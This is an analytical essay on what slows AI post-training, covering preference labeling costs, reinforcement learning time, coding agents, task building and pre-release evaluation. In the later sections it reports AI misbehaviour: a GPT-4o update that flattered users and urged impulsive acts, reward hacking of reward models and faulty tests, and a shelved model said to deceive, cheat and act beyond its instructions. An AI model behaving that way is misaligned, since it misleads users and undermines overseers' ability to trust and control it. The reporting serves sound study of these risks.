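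A team may also be able to do most of the human labeling once, before its rounds begin. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators check pairs carefully with search engines and AI tools but make the final decisions themselves. AI judges then labeled similar pairs, using the human-labeled ones as examples in their prompts. After each pass, the researchers looked for pairs that the reward model got wrong and collected more like them. Eight passes produced about a million pairs, and an automatic process then expanded the collection to 26 million without further human labeling.

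One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model tested averaged 73.8, and GPT-4o averaged 70.4. A team that copied this process might have to wait for people in each of the eight passes, but it could then reuse the reward model in many post-training rounds, at least until its own model's answers had changed too much.

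### Price and the continued demand for human labels

AI labels were already much cheaper than human ones in 2023, when Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries would cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human annotator. GPT-4 would read 830 tokens (pieces of text) and write 61, and would do this twice, with the order of the summaries swapped the second time. The annotator would read 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

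Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs around $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. The cost ratio has therefore risen from about 11 to more than 100, though the two estimates may not cover equally difficult comparisons. Lambert says the low price let many people experiment with RLHF who could not have afforded it before. For them, being able to do the research at all was a bigger change than doing it faster.

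Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but a bias that affects every label does not. Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually.

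Asking the same AI judge about each pair several times may not help. Lee and colleagues had their judge write 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the results. Its agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, which casts doubt on the idea that human labels have little bias. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of the disagreement between AI judges and people may therefore be due to human error.

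In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices after they had made them, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Fifteen AI judges caught nearly all such swaps when they could see their earlier reasoning, but missed more than half once Wu removed it. These results weaken the case for waiting weeks for human labels just because a person made them, though they don't show that people's original choices were wrong.

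### AlpacaFarm and the speed of experiments

The closest thing to a direct test of speed is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which simulates human feedback. It was meant to let researchers develop training methods on the simulated feedback, then train only the best method on real human labels. It uses 13 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models with different prompts, and reverses a quarter of the training labels at random because real annotators are inconsistent.

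Dubois and colleagues put the cost of an experiment at $70 with simulated feedback and $3,150 with human feedback. They gave the iteration time only broadly, as "hours" with simulated feedback and "days" with human feedback, but other details allow a rough estimate.

The researchers told annotators that they planned to spread about 20,000 comparisons over two weeks and that each should take up to a minute. That is at most about 333 hours of work, or 21 hours for each of the 16 annotators they selected. Training a model with reinforcement learning took less than two hours. If an experiment had to wait two weeks for labels and then trained for two hours, eliminating the wait would make it about 170 times faster, by Amdahl's formula.

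The evidence that labels were the bottleneck would be much stronger if every experiment had needed new training labels. All the training methods started from the same fine-tuned model, so they could share one set of 10,000 human comparisons, which cost $3,000. Evaluating each new model then took only 805 more human comparisons, which cost $242. At a minute per comparison, this was less than an hour's work for each annotator.

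Suppose a team spends two weeks collecting human labels, then tries ten methods in turn, each with two hours of training and a day of human evaluation. This takes about 25 days. In the simulator, the ten experiments might take a day. If the team then follows the recommended plan, it collects human labels for two weeks, trains the best method on them and evaluates the result. The total is about 16 days, or about 1.6 times faster. The speedup approaches 25 times only if the team skips the human labels at the end.

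The simulator was a good guide to which methods would do best with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues ranked eleven methods and models in simulation and again with human feedback. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98, or 0.94 when they counted only the models they had trained themselves. One of the two mismatches involved ChatGPT. In simulation, it beat a reference model 61.4% of the time, well ahead of the project's best model at 46.8%. With human judges, it was slightly behind, at 52.9% to 55.1%.

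The simulated labels were much less useful for training a model that people would use. The table shows how often people preferred each model's answers to the reference model's.

| Training | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on the 13 simulated annotators' labels | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels from one consistent GPT-4 judge | 50% |
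| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55% |

Labels from the consistent GPT-4 judge gave about half the benefit of human labels, and the judge was a poor guide for developing methods. With human labels, models improved for a while and then got worse as they learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Models showed no such decline under the GPT-4 judge's labels and evaluations, so a researcher relying on them would have trained for too long. The simulated annotators reproduced the decline, mainly because of the random errors the researchers had added.

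AlpacaFarm supports the claim that AI feedback speeds up research experiments, but it is weaker evidence about post-training rounds at a leading laboratory. Its experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, simple instructions, and judges much stronger than the model being trained. A laboratory building the strongest model has no such judges. The Google result with a model judging its own answers suggests that a stronger judge isn't always necessary, though it came from an easier task.

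### Release dates at Anthropic and Meta

Comparing Anthropic with Meta gives a rough test of whether waiting for human labels was the main limit on model releases. Anthropic published its AI feedback method in 2022 and, according to Lambert, uses it for its Claude models. Meta bought human comparisons for Llama 2 and Llama 3. If waiting for labels had been the main limit, Anthropic should have released models much more often than Meta.

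Anthropic and Meta released models at similar intervals. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, Claude 2 in July and Claude 2.1 in November. It released Claude 3 in March 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and an upgraded version of Sonnet in October, for an average gap of 3.8 months. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July, Llama 3.2 in September and Llama 3.3 in December, for an average gap of about 4.3 months. Major generations were also similarly spaced, with eight months between Claude 2 and Claude 3 and nine between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

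The comparison is weakened because the companies did not divide cleanly into those using human labels and those using AI feedback. Anthropic's published method still used human labels for helpfulness, so it may have waited for annotators too. Meta relied heavily on model-generated data for Llama 3's fine-tuning. The companies also had different staff and amounts of computing power, and each new generation required pretraining a new model, which takes a long time whoever supplies the labels.

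Anthropic sold access to its models, while Meta let others download and build on its models for free. Some of Meta's releases added to its range instead of replacing the previous model. Llama 3.2, for example, added small models and models that could process images. Anthropic could also have used faster labels to fit more rounds into the same four months.

The similar intervals are therefore weak evidence against the claim that AI feedback alone lets a company release models several times as often. They can't show whether AI feedback shortened the rounds.

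### How much time checking the judge adds

Teams that use AI feedback still have to write principles and check the judge. Writing the principles doesn't have to take long once a team has decided what it wants. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way. Models can also write the detailed criteria for individual prompts, and Lambert reproduces a template for prompting a model to write 7 to 20 criteria per science question.

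The number of human comparisons needed to check a judge depends on how precise the answer has to be. If the judge agrees with people on a share *a* of pairs, the number needed to measure that share to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

If an AI judge agrees with people 78% of the time, measuring that rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 264 comparisons. A margin of 1.5 points takes about 2,900, close to the 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task on which Lee and colleagues tested their prompts. At a minute per comparison, ten annotators could label those 2,900 in about five hours each.

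A check like this might add a day to the round if annotators are available. In the earlier worked example, instant labels plus a one-day check would shorten the round from 7.5 weeks to 7.2 for a team that overlapped labeling with engineering, and from 10 weeks to 7.2 for a team that finished each step before starting the next. But a week's wait for annotators would cancel the first team's gain, just as a week of checking did.

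Measuring accuracy may also miss serious problems. Wu deliberately corrupted the labels used to train reward models and found that the reward signal lost half its strength when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, even though the models' accuracy on pairs of answers barely changed. A safer but slower check is to train a model on the judge's labels and have people compare its answers with the previous model's.

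## Training time, engineering and task building once labels could be skipped

A team that trains mainly on verifiable rewards may need no new preference labels, but its training rounds can take longer than rounds that used them. The model has to write long answers to hard problems before it can learn from those answers. Engineers have to keep the training running, and someone has to write the problems and build the automatic checks.

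### Why long answers slow down training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats a cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, a program checks them, and the training algorithm updates the model. The updated model should write the next batch of answers, so in the simplest design no new answers can start until the slowest one in the current batch is done.

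A model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Extra chips let a team generate more answers at once, but they do much less to shorten the longest one. The time for one update is roughly

$$T = \frac{L_{\max}}{v} + T_{\text{check}} + T_{\text{update}}$$

where *L*<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest answer in tokens, *v* is the number of tokens the model writes per second, and the other two terms are the times for checking the answers and updating the model.

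In an invented example, a model writes 50 tokens per second. Most answers in a batch have 10,000 tokens and the longest has 60,000. Checking the answers takes one minute and updating the model takes four. Each update has to wait 20 minutes for the longest answer, so it takes 25 minutes in total, and a run of 1,000 updates takes about 17 days. If every answer had 10,000 tokens, the same run would take about six days. Even if only one answer in 1,000 reaches 60,000 tokens, a batch of 2,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one.

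For comparison, a reinforcement learning step for Llama 2 averaged five and a half minutes. Tasks that require tools can take longer, because a model repairing software may have to run a slow set of tests several times in one attempt.

Engineers can cap the length of answers, but a cap cuts off answers to some of the hardest problems. They can also start the next batch while the slow answers finish, but then some of the training data comes from a slightly older version of the model. Teams that train on old preference labels accept a similar compromise, though their data is weeks old rather than minutes or hours.

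Replacing preference labels with verifiable rewards removed one delay and gave teams a reason to train for longer. A check for a correct final answer is harder to exploit than a reward model, so the model being trained can often keep improving later into a run.

Published runs from 2025 were already large. The extra three weeks of reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 used about 113,000 chip-hours, roughly three times as much as the supervised fine-tuning runs in Olmo 3's final round. Computing for the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 cost about $500,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would be 250,000 chip-hours, or about three weeks on 500 chips.

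### Whether chips or researchers set the pace

In its September 2026 account of its own research, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per person running them in August was the highest since it began tracking in January 2025. Researchers were using coding agents much more, but the company's supply of computing had also grown a lot, so it's unclear from this figure which of the two caused the increase.

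OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and "become the important bottlenecks to future progress". It also describes computing power as a limit that may matter more as others ease. This forecast applies the third view to a whole laboratory.

In August 2026, new security restrictions made it harder for researchers to work with OpenAI's Astra models, and within a week the number of chips running reinforcement learning on them fell by 59.2%. Use of chips for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop and implies that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other work ready, which is some evidence that experiments were waiting for chips.

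However, a company with expensive chips will try to keep them busy even if the next experiment isn't very useful. Teams waiting for labels can also fill the time with less useful work. Busy chips show that computing is valuable, but they don't show how much sooner a round would finish with more of it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers and computing limit each other. Researchers without chips can't find out which of their ideas work, and chips without researchers have nothing worth running. The post uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to

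$$H^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where *H* is the amount of research labor, human or AI, and *C* is the computing available for research. Doubling the labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling the computing alone makes it 1.37 times as fast. A laboratory that relied only on extra labor would need 3.5 times as much of it to double its progress.

If one person on a team of eight had managed annotators full-time, no longer needing to do so would give the team 14% more labor for its other work. By this formula, progress would rise by only about 8% with the same chips.

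It is hard to separate the effect of AI assistance on Anthropic's recent acceleration from the effect of additional computing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more computing for them. Neither explanation directly involves preference labels, although an overall estimate could hide delays in particular projects.

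### Engineering with coding agents

Coding agents now do some of the engineering that used to take up a round of post-training. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that agents had completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable ones.

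Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers.

Good monitoring can save a reinforcement learning run that would otherwise have to start again. An agent monitoring one of OpenAI's GPT-2 runs, for example, might have caught the reversed reward that ruined it while the researchers slept. Better inference code could shorten every update, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers. Agents are already useful for monitoring, but they are much less reliable at writing faster inference code.

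They have also shortened some waits for help from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers who were having trouble with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. A researcher whose experiment breaks at midnight no longer has to wait for the right colleague, which saves time if that experiment was holding up the round.

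Waiting for researchers to help agents may become a new source of delay. In the six months before the September account, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI reports that by October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, and more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents at once. If several of a researcher's agents get stuck at the same time, some will have to wait. These figures measure how long agents ran and are weak evidence of how much useful work they did.

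Agents also use computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October. If the agents and the experiments draw on the same chips, a lab has to choose between faster engineering and more training.

Judging what to try may be the hardest task to automate. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI still criticized agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents' judgment may be improving.

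### Where labeling fits among the phases of research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks involved in developing a leading AI model. It is named after O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI groups its tasks into six phases and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

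Preference labeling falls mainly under "build", which covers code and datasets, but every phase includes some of it. The last column of the table is inferred from the phase descriptions.

| Phase | What it covers | Where work on preference labels would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | Choosing whether to buy labels, and on which subjects |
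| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Defining a good answer and writing instructions for annotators |
| Build | Code and datasets | Collecting comparisons |
| Run | Training, evaluation, hardware and serving | Generating answers and training the reward model |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work | Studying disagreements and comparing finished models |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Telling the vendor what to fix |

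An AI judge takes over the comparisons in the third row, but a team still has to define what counts as a good answer and study the judge's mistakes. Verifiable rewards change the "build" phase more than an AI judge does, because they replace comparisons with problems and checks. They also lengthen the "run" phase, because the model has to generate a lot of text.

OpenAI used these phases to classify the text its coding agents produced between January and August 2026. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. That category kept growing, and technical help and run monitoring also increased noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction.

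These figures show where agents work, but not what researchers wait for. An agent may write a lot of code in an hour, while a training run that needs no new code takes three weeks. The data would also omit annotators employed by an outside vendor. Classifying work by phase can't isolate post-training either. Epoch AI considered organizing its list by stage of training but decided against it, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear under several stages.

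Anthropic's figures have a similar limitation because they weight tasks by the human working time involved, so a task with little work and a long wait counts for little. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, which corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

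### What researchers named as bottlenecks in 2024

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) summarizes conversations with eight researchers from industry, academia and open-source projects. The interviews date from 2024, when human preference labels were still central to many projects. All eight researchers described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. Six emphasized planning and forming hypotheses, which mattered a lot but seemed to take relatively little time. Two mentioned generating or selecting data as promising work to automate. The summary doesn't mention preference labeling.

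The fuller version, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), gives examples of what took so long. One researcher had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single model component and painstakingly kept a spreadsheet to organize training jobs. Another expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method. Three researchers thought a shortage of compute could limit how much AI agents would help. Owen classifies creating a dataset as a kind of engineering.

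Judging by their roles, most of these researchers did not buy preference data as part of their jobs. Four had worked on large language models, and one of them concentrated on evaluating finished models. Owen also asked about daily work and what AI might automate, so someone who ordered labels and then spent three weeks debugging would naturally talk about the debugging, even if the labels arrived last. The interviews are good evidence that engineering filled researchers' days, but weaker evidence that labels never delayed a round.

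*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, addresses bottlenecks more directly. In March 2024 interviews, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company would then have 900 times as much mental labor but no extra computing power for experiments.

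Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would become the main limit, and one said a backlog of experiments had already built up for lack of computing. The researchers estimated, with great uncertainty, that overall progress might become 2 to 20 times faster. By Amdahl's formula, a 900-fold speedup of one part gives an overall speedup in that range if between 5% and 50% of the original time can't be shortened.

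Forethought's findings don't list human preference labels among the main bottlenecks, but the imagined scenario may explain that. Its AI copies could do anything a person could do at a computer, including compare two answers, so the premise already removed most of the wait for labels. The researchers could still have argued that a company needs judgments from real people, and one did raise the need for data from the physical world, in fields such as robotics.

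One interviewee also said that fine-tuning used quite a small fraction of computing and that a lack of talent limited it more than a lack of chips. Long reinforcement learning runs have made that description less accurate. The 2024 interviews therefore describe rounds built around preference labels better than current ones, and even for those rounds they suggest that engineering and experiments were a bigger constraint than annotation.

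### From comparing answers to building tasks

Someone who thinks people were the bottleneck can reply that human work never went away. Developers moved from buying comparisons to buying training tasks, rubrics for grading answers, and environments (simulated workplaces or computer systems where a model can practice). On this argument, an automatic check only makes the work of the people who built it less visible.

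Developers still buy a lot of human work. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on five sets of expert-built tasks from Surge AI, and Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, mostly from AI developers. Mercor's figure covers many kinds of work, so we can't tell from it how much money moved from preference comparisons to task building.

Lead times would be more useful than revenue, but few public figures exist. A rough calculation shows why lead times might be long. Forty specialists who each work 30 hours a week could finish 60,000 five-minute comparisons in just over four weeks. If building a task and testing its check takes eight hours, the same group would need 20 weeks to produce 3,000 tasks. These numbers are invented, but a task that requires a working software environment plainly takes longer to produce than a choice between two answers.

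Even so, the 20 weeks of task building might delay training less than the four weeks of labeling. Each batch of on-policy labels has to be collected between one version of the model and the next, but specialists can build tasks months in advance. The check scores answers from any later model within minutes, so the training signal stays on-policy without further human work. Over six rounds, the comparisons would take 25 weeks of labeling, and each round could hold up training. The tasks would take 20 weeks once, and the team could start using the first ones while specialists built the rest.

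Tasks do wear out, though for a different reason than labels. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same problem and favor the better ones. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. When a model solves a problem with probability *q*, the chance that all *n* attempts get the same result is

$$q^n + (1-q)^n$$

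With eight attempts, this chance is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, 66% for one it solves 95% of the time, and 92% for one it solves 99% of the time. A collection of problems that greatly improved one version of the model may therefore improve the next very little, and the team will need harder problems.

Developers may need new tasks for each improved model, much as they once needed new preference labels. They can order harder tasks as success rates rise, before the current ones run out. They can also train on other subjects in the meantime, or have models write some of the new problems. Developers are most likely to have to wait when a model improves faster than specialists can invent problems that it fails but a program can still check.

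A mistake in a task can delay a team more than receiving the task a few days late. If a coding test accepts programs that don't work, the model may learn to write them, and the team may notice only at the end of a three-week run. OpenAI similarly discovered its faulty safety labels only after reinforcement learning had finished. Finding such errors early requires testing the checks that grade the model's work. That is closer to software engineering than to annotation, so faster annotators wouldn't help.

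Rubrics remain closer to preference labeling, because people use them where no program can tell whether an answer is right. A specialist has to decide what a good legal memo or medical explanation should contain, and may have to revise those criteria when a model learns to satisfy them with poor answers. But a judge model applies the rubric, so the specialist doesn't have to read every new answer. Models can also draft the criteria for the specialist to correct.

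Task building is therefore a different bottleneck from preference labeling, even when the same vendors supply both. Preference labels could delay each round of training because people had to judge the newest model's outputs. Tasks are more likely to limit which subjects a team can train on and how soon it can start. The two bottlenecks are most alike when a laboratory enters a new field. It has to find specialists, explain what it wants and reject poor early work, as first-time buyers of preference labels did, and it has no older tasks to train on while it waits.

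## Evaluation and release decisions as the remaining wait

Specialists can build training tasks months before a model needs them, but evaluators can test the finished model only after training ends. Evaluation and approval therefore usually come at the end of the critical path, where a week's delay makes the round a week longer. The length of this stage has varied widely. About seven months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, while Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026.

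### Why testing comes last

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), researchers updating the models in ChatGPT often test many small changes to the training process separately, combine them in a single model and then evaluate that model for launch. The separate tests can run at any time during development, but they can't show how the changes work together. Ten changes allow 1,024 combinations, too many to train, so the team has to wait for the combined model and test it.

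Some testing can start before training ends. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training, for several months before launch. These testers did red teaming, trying to make the model misbehave. Early access lets them find faults in time to fix them. But later training can change a model's behavior, so the team has to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

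The checks before a release take time for different reasons:

| Check | What happens | What mainly determines how long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | A program or an AI judge scores answers to fixed sets of questions | Computing power and the length of the answers |
| Human trials | In-house experts try the model, then a small share of users do | Experts' time, and how long a problem takes to appear in use |
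| Safety tests | Testers look for dangerous abilities and try to provoke harmful behavior | The supply of skilled testers and their time with the model |
| The decision | Managers choose to release the model, repair it or drop it | How easily they agree, and whether they ask for more evidence |

Some of these checks have to happen in sequence. OpenAI runs its safety checks before an A/B test, which gives two versions of a model to different groups of users and compares the results.

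Having more users speeds up an A/B test only to a point. Suppose a team wants to detect a change of *δ* in the share *p* of ratings that are positive. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs roughly this many ratings for each version:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

If 90% of ratings are normally positive and the team wants to detect a drop of half a percentage point, it needs 57,600 ratings per version. A popular chatbot might collect those in a day. But finding out whether people are still using the new version after a week takes a week, no matter how many people are in the test.

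The decision can also involve several groups. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A request for another test is more likely to cause a long delay than the meetings, which may be short.

### From months of testing to days

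OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent those seven months both testing and improving the model. That was about twice as long as the 14 weeks Meta took to collect all the preference labels for Llama 2. Faster labeling might have sped up the improvements, but it would not have sped up the testing by people outside OpenAI.

Testing had apparently become much shorter by 2025. In April of that year, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days with OpenAI's newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) notes that critics had accused the company of lowering its standards to release models faster. OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the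 risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

Testing is an unusual bottleneck because a team can choose to shorten it and accept more risk. The team can't cut a three-week training run to three days and still get the same model. Competition can therefore shorten testing without making it more efficient. Some of the time saved may have come from greater efficiency, since OpenAI was also expanding its automated tests to keep up with more frequent updates.

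### Plentiful feedback and a missing test

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

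OpenAI did not lack human feedback. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand had rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would have received 500,000 ratings a week, twice the number of comparisons in the largest weekly batch for Llama 2. A user who rates an answer judges it alone instead of comparing it with another, as preference labeling requires, but the ratings are still human judgments of the current model's answers, and OpenAI did not have to order them from a vendor.

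The feedback seems to have contributed to the problem. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In its review, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the launch tests measured it. The company weighed the favorable results against the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

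Running the A/B test on more people would probably not have helped, because people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI needed a test designed to detect flattery, or a rule that gave more weight to the experts' doubts, and it promised both. It also said it would block launches over issues such as deception or personality even when the evidence was only qualitative, and that it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes may well lengthen evaluation.

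The mistake probably set OpenAI back by more than the few days it took to correct. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Withdrawing an update could waste much of ten weeks' work, though the team could presumably reuse the parts that had not caused trouble.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work several times while it strengthened its safeguards. The table covers only how these pauses affected its schedule.

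| When | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| From August 7 | Work on Astra models that did not meet new security requirements | Until the team had moved each job to a more secure system |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
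| September 28 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently |

The two pauses of known length add up to 25 days. The September pause ended 73 days after the container service OpenAI used for training went offline on July 20, so a model affected by both pauses would have lost about a third of that time. For comparison, the wait for labels in a round of Llama 2 was at most 19 days, and probably much less.

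OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the overhead continued after work resumed. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models added about 20% to the computing needed to generate the monitored text. If a 21-day training run spends 80% of its time generating answers, and monitoring shares the same chips, the run would take 16% longer, or a little over 24 days.

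Approval has also moved earlier in the round. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the process OpenAI had set out by November. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it in their ordinary work and another before the public can use it. A model can therefore wait for approval several times, although staff can prepare some of the evidence while training continues.

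OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision as a delay. For customers it largely was one, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. The team that built GPT-6.1 may have lost much more time, depending on how much of the team's work went into the next model.

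OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

These delays fit the view that relieving one bottleneck exposes another, but faster labels did not cause them. OpenAI tightened its requirements because its models had become more capable and had behaved in ways it had not authorized. It would have faced the same problem with equally capable models trained on human labels.

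### A stalled model and a stalled laboratory

OpenAI's August restrictions, described earlier, show how differently a delay can affect one model and the company as a whole. A 17.2% rise in computing for other models made up for about 85% of Astra's 59.2% drop. If Astra models had been using *A* and the others *B*, then

$$0.172\,B = 0.85 \times 0.592\,A$$

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing in the jobs OpenAI analyzed.

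Work on Astra slowed sharply while the laboratory stayed busy. But the replacement work may have been less valuable, since researchers had presumably been running the experiments they thought were best. If an hour of replacement work was worth half as much as an hour of Astra work, OpenAI lost about 9% of the value of its reinforcement learning computing that week, even though it used only about 2% less.

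Astra was not delayed for long either. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to September 3, 27 days after the restrictions began. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority access to the more secure systems, so the tests needed for release may have resumed sooner than other experiments.

The same distinction applies to waiting for preference labels. A late batch of labels could hold up one model for a week while other teams used its chips, so the company would lose almost no computing time. Labels could then be the bottleneck for that model but not for the laboratory as a whole.

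### How little release dates reveal

Google's releases in the autumn of 2026 are the best evidence that approval need not take months. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI was also quick before it shelved GPT-6.1. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the same month as GPT-6 Astra.

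If Google had approved its models one at a time, starting each review after the previous release, the reviews could have taken no more than about two and a third weeks on average. But it may well have reviewed several at once. Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, shows why frequent releases are compatible with slow work. When work arrives and leaves at a steady rate,

$$\text{models in progress} = \text{releases per week} \times \text{weeks each model takes}$$

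Four releases in seven weeks is about 0.57 a week. At that rate, Google would have had two models in progress at a time if each took three and a half weeks from the start of post-training to release, or about seven if each took 12 weeks. The release dates fit both possibilities.

The dates can mislead in other ways too. Developers can make several models of different sizes from much of the same work, so a second release may need far less training and testing than the first. They can also release a model gradually, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could use at first. Canceled models have no release date, so GPT-6.1 Astra would not appear in a count of OpenAI's releases, no matter how many rounds went into it. A company may also hold a finished model for a planned event or hurry one out because a competitor has just released something better.

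### Whether faster labels can shorten this stage

An AI judge can shorten the part of evaluation in which people compare answers, but not the other checks. A test in which an agent works on a job for three days takes at least three days, even if the grading is instant. As developers train models for longer tasks, these tests will probably take up more of the round.

AI judges are most useful once people know what to look for. After flattery became a known problem with GPT-4o, OpenAI could have used an AI judge to score thousands of answers for it. OpenAI had no such test before launching the update, and a judge that favored agreeable answers might have rated the update highly.

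OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model built for long tasks. A limited trial among employees revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on what it had learned. People had to use the model for a while to discover the failures, but automatic tests could then check later models for them.

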